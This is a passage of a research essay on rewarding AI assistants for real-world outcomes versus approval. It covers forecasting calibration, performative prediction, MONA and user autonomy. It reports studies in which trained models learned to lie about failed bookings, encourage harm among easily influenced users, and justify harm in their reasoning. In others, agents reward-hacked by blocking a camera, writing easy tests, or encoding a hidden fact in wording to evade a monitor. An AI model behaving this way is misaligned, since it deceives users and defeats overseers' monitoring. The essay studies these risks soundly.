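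In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, the division raised the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% from 8% to 39%. In one case the model reasoned that Donald Trump was very unlikely to say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event, then gave a probability of exactly zero. Ye and colleagues found that the division made probabilities steadily worse during training but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the damage. Mantic also left the division out.

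Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, identify another cause. They trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. If the model reasons soundly to an estimate of 70% and the team loses, training makes all of that reasoning a little less likely. In their experiments, this corrupted the model's written reasoning, even though the effect should average out over many games.

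The first remedy replaced the single result with the share of past teams that had won from a similar position. For an event with a 70% chance, one result has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, while the average of 400 similar cases has one of about 2. The second remedy masked the reasoning, so that training adjusted only the forecast at the end. With the new reward, a 7-billion-parameter model forecasting without written reasoning was as well calibrated as the betting market. Masking preserved the reasoning and kept it consistent with the forecast. This is valuable in an assistant because users can't judge a forecast by its explanation if the explanation no longer leads to it.

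There are a great many football plays to average over, but the lunch box seller has launched only eight products. Three succeeded, and that success rate has a standard error of 17 percentage points. For questions like his, the developer has to accept noisy results and compensate by using many different questions. Having the model forecast each event on several dates, as Ye and colleagues did, gives it more practice with evidence, and this improved scores in their study. But their 3,965 training forecasts still depended on only 1,028 results.

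Human forecasts can supply some of the missing information. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to correct other models' forecasts, using both the outcome of each question and the spread of people's forecasts on it. Training on both worked better than training on outcomes alone for separating events that happened from events that didn't. However, a crowd's forecast is a judgement made before the outcome is known, so a model that learns from it may pick up the crowd's mistakes. There are also no prediction markets for questions as specific as those about one man's lunch boxes.

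### How good AI forecasters are now

AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on typical tournament questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though four of the professionals did better than every individual AI system. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

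The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. The objection has some merit, but Wilson's comparison used current human forecasters and got a similar result.

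These results are weaker evidence of how much training on outcomes contributes. The leading system on ForecastBench combines search with an ensemble of models, and Mantic beat most professionals in a tournament in autumn 2025 before it had trained a model of its own. The forecasting questions also differ from users' questions. Almost any question a user asks before making a decision, such as "If I order 1,000, will I sell 625?", calls for a conditional forecast, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists among the remaining challenges.

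### Easy questions and skill scores

A developer who compares models by raw scores will favour whichever one had the easier questions. If an event happens 99% of the time, a forecaster who always says 99% has an expected Brier score of

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² ≈ 0.01.

That score is nearly perfect, but the user learns only the base rate. The better of the two weather forecasters described earlier scores 0.13, which looks thirteen times worse, although her forecasts are far more useful.

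A skill score corrects this by comparing the forecaster with someone who only knows the base rate:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average Brier score / average Brier score from always stating the base rate).

The 99% forecaster's skill is 0, because the two averages are the same. Always saying 30% in the rainy town scores 0.21, so the better weather forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.13 / 0.21, or 0.38. A negative skill would mean that the user should ignore the forecaster and look up the base rate.

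Mantic's trained model scored 45.8 points. Always answering 18.8%, the rate at which similar questions in the previous tournament had ended in yes, would have scored 22.3. A forecaster who knew only how often such questions end in yes could therefore have earned nearly half of the model's points.

For a reward, it is safer to subtract than to divide. If the true chance is q, the forecast is p and the base rate is b, the forecaster's average advantage over the base rate is

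(b − q)² − (p − q)².

An honest forecast still scores highest, since the second term is zero only when p equals q. The first term is the largest possible gain on the question, and it is zero when the base rate is already right. Dividing one score by the other separately for each question would mean that honest forecasts no longer score highest, for much the same reason as GRPO's division. If the base rate and the true chance were both 30%, the best-scoring forecast would be about 7%.

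The subtraction changes nothing when a developer chooses the questions and compares several answers to the same one, because every answer loses the same amount. It matters when the assistant can influence which questions count. An assistant that helps users write predictions could raise its raw score, but not its skill-based reward, by suggesting ones that are almost certain to come true, such as that the seller will sell at least ten lunch boxes.

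### Who chooses the questions

The developer also has to choose the base rate, and a poor choice makes a forecaster look skilful. If the base rate is the success rate of all new products, the assistant can beat that rate just by noticing that this seller has an established shop. A stricter comparison uses the best forecast that was already available. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) made this comparison for ForecastBench's market questions, where forecasters receive the current market price. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that none of the 527 forecasters on the site, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse.

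Skill scores don't ensure that the questions matter, either. An assistant could look for obscure questions with misleading base rates and score higher on them than on the seller's decision. The questions should come from decisions users need to make, with thresholds such as the seller's 625. Before anyone knows the results, the developer can pick at random which of these questions to score.

Public questions leave out much of what users ask. Markets cover events that many people want to bet on and that a public source can settle. Dai and colleagues also excluded sports, weather and cryptocurrency as hard to model. A model that forecasts elections and product launches well may know little about whether a particular café will fill on Sundays, and nobody will find out unless some café owners share their takings. (A forecast that persuades an owner to act can also change the result, which is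 a separate difficulty.)

### Why a calibrated model can leave its user miscalibrated

Even if a developer solves all of these problems and the assistant's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, the forecasts are calibrated only in aggregate, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. If half of them go to experienced sellers, whose product launches succeed 90% of the time, and half to beginners, whose launches succeed 50% of the time, the average is still 70%. A beginner who believes the assistant will be overconfident, and may remain so about every product he launches.

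Users can also count the same evidence twice. The seller might reach 70% from his pre-order test, then show the test to the assistant, which also reaches 70%. If he treats this as an independent second opinion, he will multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3) and arrive at 84%. An assistant can reduce this risk by telling him that its estimate is based on the same test.

Some users read "70%" as "yes", or skip the number and remember the tone. Scoring the reader's forecasts seems to account for this, since the reward depends on what she ends up believing, but it could make the assistant less honest if readers don't take probabilities at face value. Band and colleagues' readers did. Suppose the assistant is 70% confident, but users who read "70%" become 84% sure because they exaggerate every probability in the same way. The assistant would score best by writing about 60%, which leaves them at 70%. It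 would learn to misstate its confidence to correct its users, with all the drawbacks of doing that secretly. If users ignored probabilities altogether, only wording or tone could change their forecasts, and training would favour whatever changed them.

A developer could avoid this by using the two signals for different purposes. The model's stated probability would itself have to score well for accuracy. The developer would use the reader's score only to choose between honest ways of presenting that probability, such as "70%" on its own or "70%, so about three launches in ten like this one fail". To find out which presentation works better, the developer would need forecasts from ordinary users who haven't been screened with a reading test and who have their own hopes and knowledge about the outcome.

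## When rewarding outcomes gives an assistant reasons to influence people

People act on advice and forecasts, so an assistant can change the results that its developer later rewards. Suppose a fitness assistant's reward depends on how many steps the user takes each day, one of the signals that Silver and Sutton suggest. The assistant could raise the count by recommending a walk she enjoys. It could also frighten her about her heart until she walks for three hours a day, persuade her to give up swimming because swimming adds no steps, or tell her to wear the tracker on bumpy bus rides. All four raise the reward, but only the first does so through better advice, while the others change the user, her goal or the recorded step count.

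The assistant doesn't need to intend any of this. Training makes whatever behaviour came before a high reward more likely, and a step count doesn't show why it rose. A paid rater judges only the text, but a reward that arrives six months later depends on everything the user thinks and does in the meantime, so training could favour any way of influencing her that raises the reward. Asking her afterwards may not reveal the problem, because someone who now believes that swimming is pointless may sincerely thank the assistant. A more capable assistant that knows her well and talks to her every day would have more ways to change her.

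### What a model learned from users' ratings

Early evidence that training can produce such behaviour comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved well in nearly all their tests, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models. The researchers then trained it to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. There were four settings:

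| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Say that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
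| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of them did so, and gave the model background on each user that hinted at whether they were easily influenced. The model learned to encourage harm among the easily influenced users and behave properly with the rest.

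Training on user ratings can teach an assistant to encourage harm only with the users who like it, even if they are a small minority. Suppose 2% of users give +1 to answers that encourage harm and −1 to answers that don't, and the other 98% do the reverse. Encouraging harm with everyone earns an average of −0.96, behaving properly with everyone earns +0.96, and giving each group what it likes earns +1. Treating the groups differently gains only 0.04 over behaving properly, but the ratings include no penalty for it.

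The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, even as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead asked users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. When the therapy model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, which could easily have misled a reviewer who relied on that reasoning.

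The experiment used user approval as the reward, so it mainly shows the risks of training on thumbs-ups. Delayed ratings would correct some of the behaviour, because a user who believes a false booking confirmation will find out at the airport and rate the assistant badly. But a user who takes the assistant's advice not to travel never learns that the booking failed, and may be grateful for the advice.

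The advice setting comes closest to a hindsight rating, because users acted on the advice before giving some of their ratings. Users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so training rewarded the assistant for persuading them to follow it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this good experience was unrealistic. Still, a first cigarette can be pleasant, and a rating given a week later would miss harm that takes decades to appear.

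Rewarding measured results would stop a user's mood from affecting the reward, but the assistant may still know a great deal about the user. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer. An assistant rewarded for users' step counts could learn which people walk more when they are frightened. Nobody has shown this with real users, and Williams and colleagues used only simulated ones. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten turns, which might have produced more elaborate manipulation, but the training was unstable and harm did not clearly increase.

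### Forecasts that change what they predict

Rewarding an assistant only for accurate forecasts can still give it a stake in what happens, because a forecast can affect its own accuracy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges her a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself less accurate. If an app predicts a traffic jam, drivers may avoid the road, which makes the jam less likely.

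Suppose a student asks whether she will pass an exam in June. If the assistant says 70%, she keeps studying and has a 70% chance. If it says 5%, she gives up and has a 5% chance. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their expected Brier scores are

0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

Lower scores are better, so an assistant judged only on accuracy does better by discouraging her. Making her 95% likely to pass would score just as well, but talking someone into failing is much easier than guaranteeing that she passes.

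The earlier remedy for easy questions, subtracting the score of a base-rate forecast, strengthens this incentive. If 60% of similar students pass, an honest forecast of 70% beats the base rate by (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 on average. Sending the discouraging message and forecasting 5% beats it by (0.6 − 0.05)² = 0.30. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. If a rival forecaster also reads the discouraging message and forecasts 5%, the two scores cancel, and the assistant gains nothing from having made the result easy to predict.

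The Brier score can even reward a false forecast. Suppose another student's chance of passing is 20% plus half of whatever probability the assistant states. The only honest forecast is 40%, because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%, and its expected score is 0.24. If the assistant says 0%, her chance falls to 20% and the expected score improves to 0.20, the best possible. The assistant is therefore rewarded for telling her that she is certain to fail when she still has a 20% chance of passing.

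A forecast that matches the outcome it causes, like the 40%, is called a fixed point. A fixed point exists as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount this result as a later answer to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who believed that published forecasts inevitably invalidated themselves. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) develops scoring rules for yes/no questions that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point. These rules would help the second student but not the first, because 5% and 70% are both fixed points for the first. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions affect them,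 but also that such predictions are often undesirable.

Rewarding accuracy can also penalise a useful warning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes wanting an accurate prediction from wanting to influence the result, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it. If an assistant gives a student an 80% chance of failing and she passes because the warning made her study, the assistant is penalised with a Brier score of 0.64. It would be more helpful to say "80% if you carry on as you are, 30% if you study every evening", but only the forecast for what she actually does can be scored.

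The effects can also build up over time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers train a model and its predictions then change the data. If an assistant discourages students who attend a weak school, more of them fail, and the next version learns from their results that such students rarely pass.

### The case for approval

Some researchers conclude that developers should keep results out of training and reward good reasoning instead. The research organisation Ought (2022) calls this supervising process. Its example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had not launched many similar telescopes, but they expected this one to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought argues that a system trained on results will eventually game the way developers measure them. It adds that results are often unavailable for the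 questions that matter most, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years.

Approval in this proposal involves more thought than a thumbs-up, because Ought would give a supervisor time and AI tools to examine a business decision thoroughly before anyone acts on it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar idea in 2014, "approval-directed agents", which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length. Such an agent will probably be mediocre if its overseer is careless, whereas an agent with a badly chosen goal may work against its user.

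Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this approach into a training method and tested it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step earns credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA, a step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing what the step led to.

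Suppose an assistant helps the lunch box seller choose a sales target, and later earns a reward if he reaches it. An overseer gives 0.8 for suggesting 625 sales, the number at which he recovers his money, and 0.5 for suggesting ten. The expected later rewards are 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. Ordinary training (with γ at 1) adds the two rewards, giving 1.1 for suggesting 625 and 1.4 for suggesting ten, so it favours the useless target. MONA uses only the overseer's scores, so it favours 625.

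In one experiment with the same structure, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. The researchers rewarded the tests for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

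In a simpler experiment, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box in the hole. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The third experiment is the most relevant to hindsight ratings. A model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries, while a monitor checked that the summaries left out a fact that the decision was supposed to ignore. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the fact in its choice of words, but MONA did not. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result that followed when a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the model learned to influence the copy by encoding the fact again.

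Farquhar and colleagues see this as a warning about Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation. That method keeps the assistant's claims from changing the simulated facts, but the simulated customer still reads the conversation before deciding what to buy. Training can therefore reward the assistant for saying whatever steers her towards purchases the evaluator will like.

The two methods address different problems, however. MONA removes the incentive to use earlier steps to set up a later reward. It doesn't stop an assistant from flattering someone in a single answer, and the assistant can still gain by misleading the overseer. Hindsight simulation reduced false claims in single conversations, a problem assistants already have. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they expect better monitoring to be enough for now. Their experiments were also artificial.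 In the programming task, for example, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

MONA also limits how good an assistant can become. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably not produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. Silver and Sutton want systems to be trained on results so that they can find such strategies. But a strategy that baffles the overseer might work by manipulating people, and the overseer can't tell whether it does.

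Commercial pressure also favours training on outcomes. Ought concedes that training a whole system directly on a measure almost always improves its score on that measure, as has often happened in the history of machine learning. Companies that can count sales may train assistants to increase them rather than wait for a supervisor's opinion.

### Can users correct a bad reward?

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, makes a more sweeping criticism of Silver and Sutton's proposal. If the reward depends on the user's step count, a powerful AI could attach her step tracker to a paint shaker or force her to exercise. If it depends on her Spanish exam results, the AI could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the AI could pressure her into reporting that she is satisfied, or change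 her so that she is.

Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this objection. They argue that an agent that learns from experience could notice when it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and that users' feedback could gradually correct a bad reward. People similarly revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming them. Silver and Sutton admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes replies that adjusting the mixture of signals does not help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous. He also thinks short-term rewards and MONA would prevent the long-term planning that makes such agents valuable. He says he has no solution of his own.

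The risk depends largely on whether people can notice a problem and still correct it. A chat assistant can't force anyone to exercise, and its developer can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Byrnes expects ordinary debugging to keep working for systems like those of early 2025, but he fears future agents that learn almost everything from rewards. Some problems are also hard to notice. The user who gave up swimming shows no distress, and the 2% of users whom Williams and colleagues' model singled out would hardly affect an average.

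### Combining results with approval

Developers can use results without rewarding the assistant for each one. One option is to train several versions on the approval of well-informed reviewers, then compare the finished versions by how their users fare, as in the trial with café owners. A developer who picks the best of eight versions uses the results once, while one who trains on results uses them to adjust the assistant after every batch of conversations. Picking a version therefore creates less pressure towards influencing people, though the pressure accumulates if the developer keeps choosing winners this way.

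Such a trial should look for small groups who do badly. If 98% of users gain 0.1 points of well-being and 2% lose 1 point, the average still rises by 0.078 points. The trial should also include measures that weren't used in the reward. If a fitness assistant's users take more steps but feel worse and have stopped swimming, the step count is misleading, as the easy tests were in the programming experiment.

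Reviewers can also learn from results. A reviewer who knows how a hundred cafés did after opening on Sundays will judge advice about opening on Sundays better than one who doesn't. Ideally, those cafés shouldn't be the assistant's own users, because any successes it obtained through manipulation would make manipulative advice look good.

The developer can reward only forecasts of outcomes that the assistant had no chance to affect. Public events and past cases mostly qualify. For personal questions, the developer could have the model write forecasts in a separate run, hide a random sample of them from users, and train only on the hidden ones. If the first student never sees the forecast, her chance stays at 70% whatever number the model gives. Stating 70% still scores 0.21, but stating 5% now scores 0.63, and since lower is better, the honest forecast does much better. However, some users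 would go without a forecast that might have helped them.

If users set their goals in advance, the assistant can't earn a reward by lowering the target later. This works best if the user writes the goal down before the conversation, since the assistant could otherwise suggest an easy one, such as selling ten lunch boxes. But it doesn't stop the assistant from improperly influencing the user or the report of the outcome. In Byrnes's example, the Spanish learner chose her own goal, and the AI could still bribe her examiner.

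A developer can also limit how far into the future rewards count. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and relies on the overseer's judgement after that. In the box experiment, counting rewards over more steps tended to improve performance but also made blocking the camera more likely. A shorter limit makes the reward more like a thumbs-up, and it does not protect users from a single persuasive message. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two turns.

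Ought suggests a compromise for business advice, in which a supervisor shortlists several options that look about equally good and a model trained to predict long-term results picks one. The model can't pick an option the supervisor has rejected, however profitable it looks. But the supervisor will still miss some bad options. If one approved option in 100 is secretly manipulative and each shortlist has four options, about 4% of shortlists will contain a manipulative one, and the model may well pick it because manipulation gets results. A random choice from the shortlist would be manipulative only 1% of the time. A developer might accept the added risk for advice about whether to open on Sundays, a decision the owner can reverse, but not for advice about a user's medication.

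## Conflicts with helpfulness and autonomy

An assistant can hinder its users even if it has no incentive to manipulate them. The procedure described so far requires people to state predictions, run tests and return with results, but most people who open a chat window want something simpler. Some users who give an accurate assistant lower ratings may miss the flattery, but others may have a fair complaint about the extra work.

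### An answer or an exercise

Suppose a tenant asks whether a clause in her lease is normal. If the assistant replies by asking how likely she thinks that is, it gives her a task instead of an answer. The assistant could answer first and then invite her to make an estimate, but its answer will anchor that estimate. A developer who needs to compare users' estimates from before and after they see the answer can collect them from volunteers and have the assistant answer everyone else first.

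Answering first does not help when the answer itself stops the user from learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, who practised mathematics problems and then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4. Others used a version with safeguards, which gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions and teachers' advice in its instructions. A control group practised without AI. The table sets the control group's scores at 100.

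| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 148 | 83 |
| GPT-4 with safeguards | 227 | About 100 |

The ordinary version raised students' scores while they had it but left them worse off once it was removed. They did not think they had learned less, so their own ratings would not have revealed the harm. The safeguards prevented most of this harm, but students who more than doubled their practice scores still did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI. The experiment also can't show how much the hints contributed, because only the safeguarded version had the correct solutions. The exam came soon after the practice, so the effects over a school year could be larger or smaller.

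Students are at school to learn, whereas the tenant may never read another lease. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, accepts reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction in their study of Claude conversations, arguing that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. A sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, has lost a skill without losing any control over his life.

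By that test, recognising when a confident claim is probably wrong is a skill worth protecting, unlike formatting a spreadsheet. The test is hard to apply when users don't say what they want, or want two things that conflict. A student who writes "just give me the answer" wants to finish the worksheet but also to pass the exam. The assistant can give her the answer and invite her to try the next problem herself first. If she refuses, the assistant has to choose between doing what she asked and helping her prepare for the exam.

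### Grief and crisis

When someone wants comfort, the best policy is not to test their beliefs against outcomes. Suppose a man whose wife died last month tells an assistant that he will never be happy again. His sentence has the form of a prediction, but it would be callous to ask what level of happiness would prove him wrong, and by what date. The assistant can acknowledge how bad things are for the man without confirming that they will never improve. Anderson and colleagues argue for this separation of emotional support from endorsement in a position paper on an assistant mode designed for long-term well-being.

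The policy fails if the man mentions in his next message that he is about to accept an offer on the house. That decision is large and hard to reverse, and he may be in a poor state to make it. An assistant that stays silent because the conversation is about grief would also be failing him. The most useful check may be to ask whether the buyer can wait a month.

Fixed rules work poorly here. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues warn that a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this doesn't help, may learn more generally that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs. A rule of always asking for a probability would carry the same risk, since an assistant trained to ask even a widower for a number might learn to care more about its records than about him.

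Asking someone who is losing touch with reality for a prediction can make things worse. Suppose a user is convinced that his neighbours are having him followed, and the assistant asks what he would expect to see if he were right. He says that a grey van will pass the house on Tuesday. Grey vans pass on most days whether or not anyone is following him, so seeing one is no evidence that he is right. But he will spend Tuesday at the window and take the van as proof.

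Anderson and colleagues suggest watching for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. The assistant would then slow down, name the pattern, and eventually suggest outside help. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking how to interpret someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeated for weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship. Anderson and colleagues did not test these steps, and an assistant that sees only one conversation may miss the pattern or find it where there is none.

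### Questions of value

No result can settle a question of value, so an assistant that treats every question as a forecast may answer an easier question than the one the user asked. It could instead split the question and check only the factual part. Sharma and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She could be wrong about the facts, believing the land is poor scrub when it shelters endangered species. She could be pressured into a judgement about nature and jobs that isn't really hers. Or she could ask an assistant to write her public comment and send something that doesn't express her view.

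An assistant can help her check the first by finding a survey of the site, and the last by asking whether the draft expresses what she means. It should leave the judgement in between to her. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them even if this is meant to help.

Splitting the question still doesn't keep the assistant neutral. She can check a forecast of how many jobs the development will create by a given date, but she has no similar test for what the forest means to people who walk in it. If the assistant offers three ways to check the economic claims and none for the rest, she may feel that the economic side is the serious one. The assistant can tell her that the part it can't test may matter more, but that sentence may influence her less than a page of figures.

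### When the measure misses the point

The same problem arises when the user has a definite goal. If the café owner's takings pass €600 every Sunday in June, she has succeeded by her written prediction, but she may have lost the only day she used to spend with her daughter. The best protection is for her to choose the measure herself and add a second one, such as how many Sundays she had free. But she may not know in advance what she will miss, and a number she checks every week can become the goal just because it is available.

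A developer could instead measure how her life is going as a whole. Anderson and colleagues point to established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Her scores would fall if losing her Sundays made her unhappy, but they would also depend on everything else in her life. Experts also disagree about what such questionnaires should measure. Anderson and colleagues contrast pleasure with Aristotle's idea of flourishing through a life lived well, and they decline to choose between them. An athlete in hard training may feel little pleasure but still be flourishing. In practice, the developer will have to choose before training a model.

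In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains why its models should follow instructions instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own initiative. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This concern is about society, but it applies with similar force to a company that decides what counts as a good life for its users.

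### Following up without prying

To show users how things turned out, somebody has to record what they hoped for and find out what happened. A log of people's predictions about their marriages, health and money would be among the most sensitive records a company could hold. The best way to handle this is to collect very little. The lunch box seller can type "540" without connecting his shop's accounts, and the record can stay on his own computer, as the browsing history did in the BITE study.

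Collecting less data makes the results less reliable, since a seller who types in his own figure can round it up. Even a minimal follow-up can do harm. Suppose a woman tells the assistant in March that she has a 60% chance of leaving her husband by the summer, and in June a reminder appears on the family's shared tablet. Or a couple records a forecast about fertility treatment, and a cheerful request for the result arrives the week after a miscarriage. The reminder should not mention its subject, and the user should be able to choose its date and channel and delete it at any time. Even with these controls, the husband in the first example hasn't agreed to a record that is partly about him.

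The other measures that would protect vulnerable users need more data. An assistant can't notice that someone has slept badly for two weeks unless it remembers previous conversations. A developer can't both keep almost no data and watch for slow decline, so users need to know which they have agreed to.

### Steering people for their own good

A more general objection to all these cases is that steering people towards tests they didn't ask for seems paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with their choices for their own benefit. The obvious defence is that a suggestion doesn't force anyone. The seller can ignore the assistant and order his stock, and if he does run the test, he will choose with better information.

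This defence is sound for a single suggestion, but weaker for an assistant that talks to someone every day and chooses which of their plans to question. If the assistant proposes tests only for plans it would advise against, users will soon read a proposed test as disapproval. It should choose which plans to question by what is at stake, and that includes timid decisions. For example, if a nurse plans to turn down a promotion because she is sure she would hate managing people, the assistant could suggest that she cover for her manager for a fortnight before deciding.

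Some people also have good reasons not to want to hear the odds. A singer may know that few singers earn a living from music and still want to spend two years trying. She isn't mistaken, so the assistant has nothing to correct, and a monthly reminder of the odds would only spoil those years.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have written about this tension, and both allow for an assistant that suggests checks. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI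 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's "ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". Helping a seller find out whether he is right fits that description well.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, it can tell a user who is about to send an angry email that she might regret it, but it must not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. In the seller's case, the assistant may tell him that a pre-order test could change his mind, but it must not delay his order because it expects him to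 be grateful later.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also allows users to explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request merely from what they seem to want to hear. The singer can therefore ask for encouragement and get it, but the model should not treat the seller's excitement as a request for encouragement.

Anthropic gives similar weight to users' long-term flourishing and their autonomy. It wants Claude to avoid flattery and forms of reliance that don't serve users. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", and it describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern but should then fix the bug as asked. Anthropic is just as critical of help that hedges everything, because being unhelpful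 also has downsides.

Both documents require honesty, which limits how a model may steer users. Anthropic counts honesty as part of being ethical, which generally takes priority over being helpful, and OpenAI asks the model to be truthful about what it is uncertain about. A model that secretly understated its confidence to make users more cautious, as in the blood cell experiment, would break both companies' rules no matter how well the tactic worked.

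Anthropic's document says in one sentence that Anthropic wants people to "leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off", which conflicts with training on outcomes instead of approval. In context, Anthropic is rejecting addictive design, but how people feel as they leave is an approval signal. The seller who learns that his plan has a 45% chance of success may leave feeling worse but be much better off by October.

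The guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't settle how often an assistant should suggest a check or how hard it should press for one. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

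### The case for a well-being mode, and the case against

Anderson and colleagues would resolve much of the conflict by letting users choose. Their proposed mode offers three roles: a concierge that does what the user asks, a collaborator that thinks things through with her, and a coach that challenges her when it matters. When the coach disagrees, it must briefly explain why, citing the evidence or her stated goals, and she can overrule it or switch roles. The company would also have to disclose what each mode is optimised for. Anderson and colleagues see no need to change how assistants handle coding or summaries, where people can judge the result immediately.

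The proposal answers the most basic objection about paternalism, since nobody gets a coach without asking for one. But if the user can leave whenever she likes, she will probably leave when the coach is most useful. Suppose she chooses the coach in January, while calm, because she knows she makes rash decisions. In June she is furious with her employer, and the coach asks her to wait a day before resigning. She switches to the concierge, which writes the letter. Letting her switch means the coach fails in the situation she chose it for, but stopping her would overrule an adult about her own job. She could agree in January to a one-hour delay before any switch, which many people would accept, though a delay she can't cancel would still overrule her for that hour.

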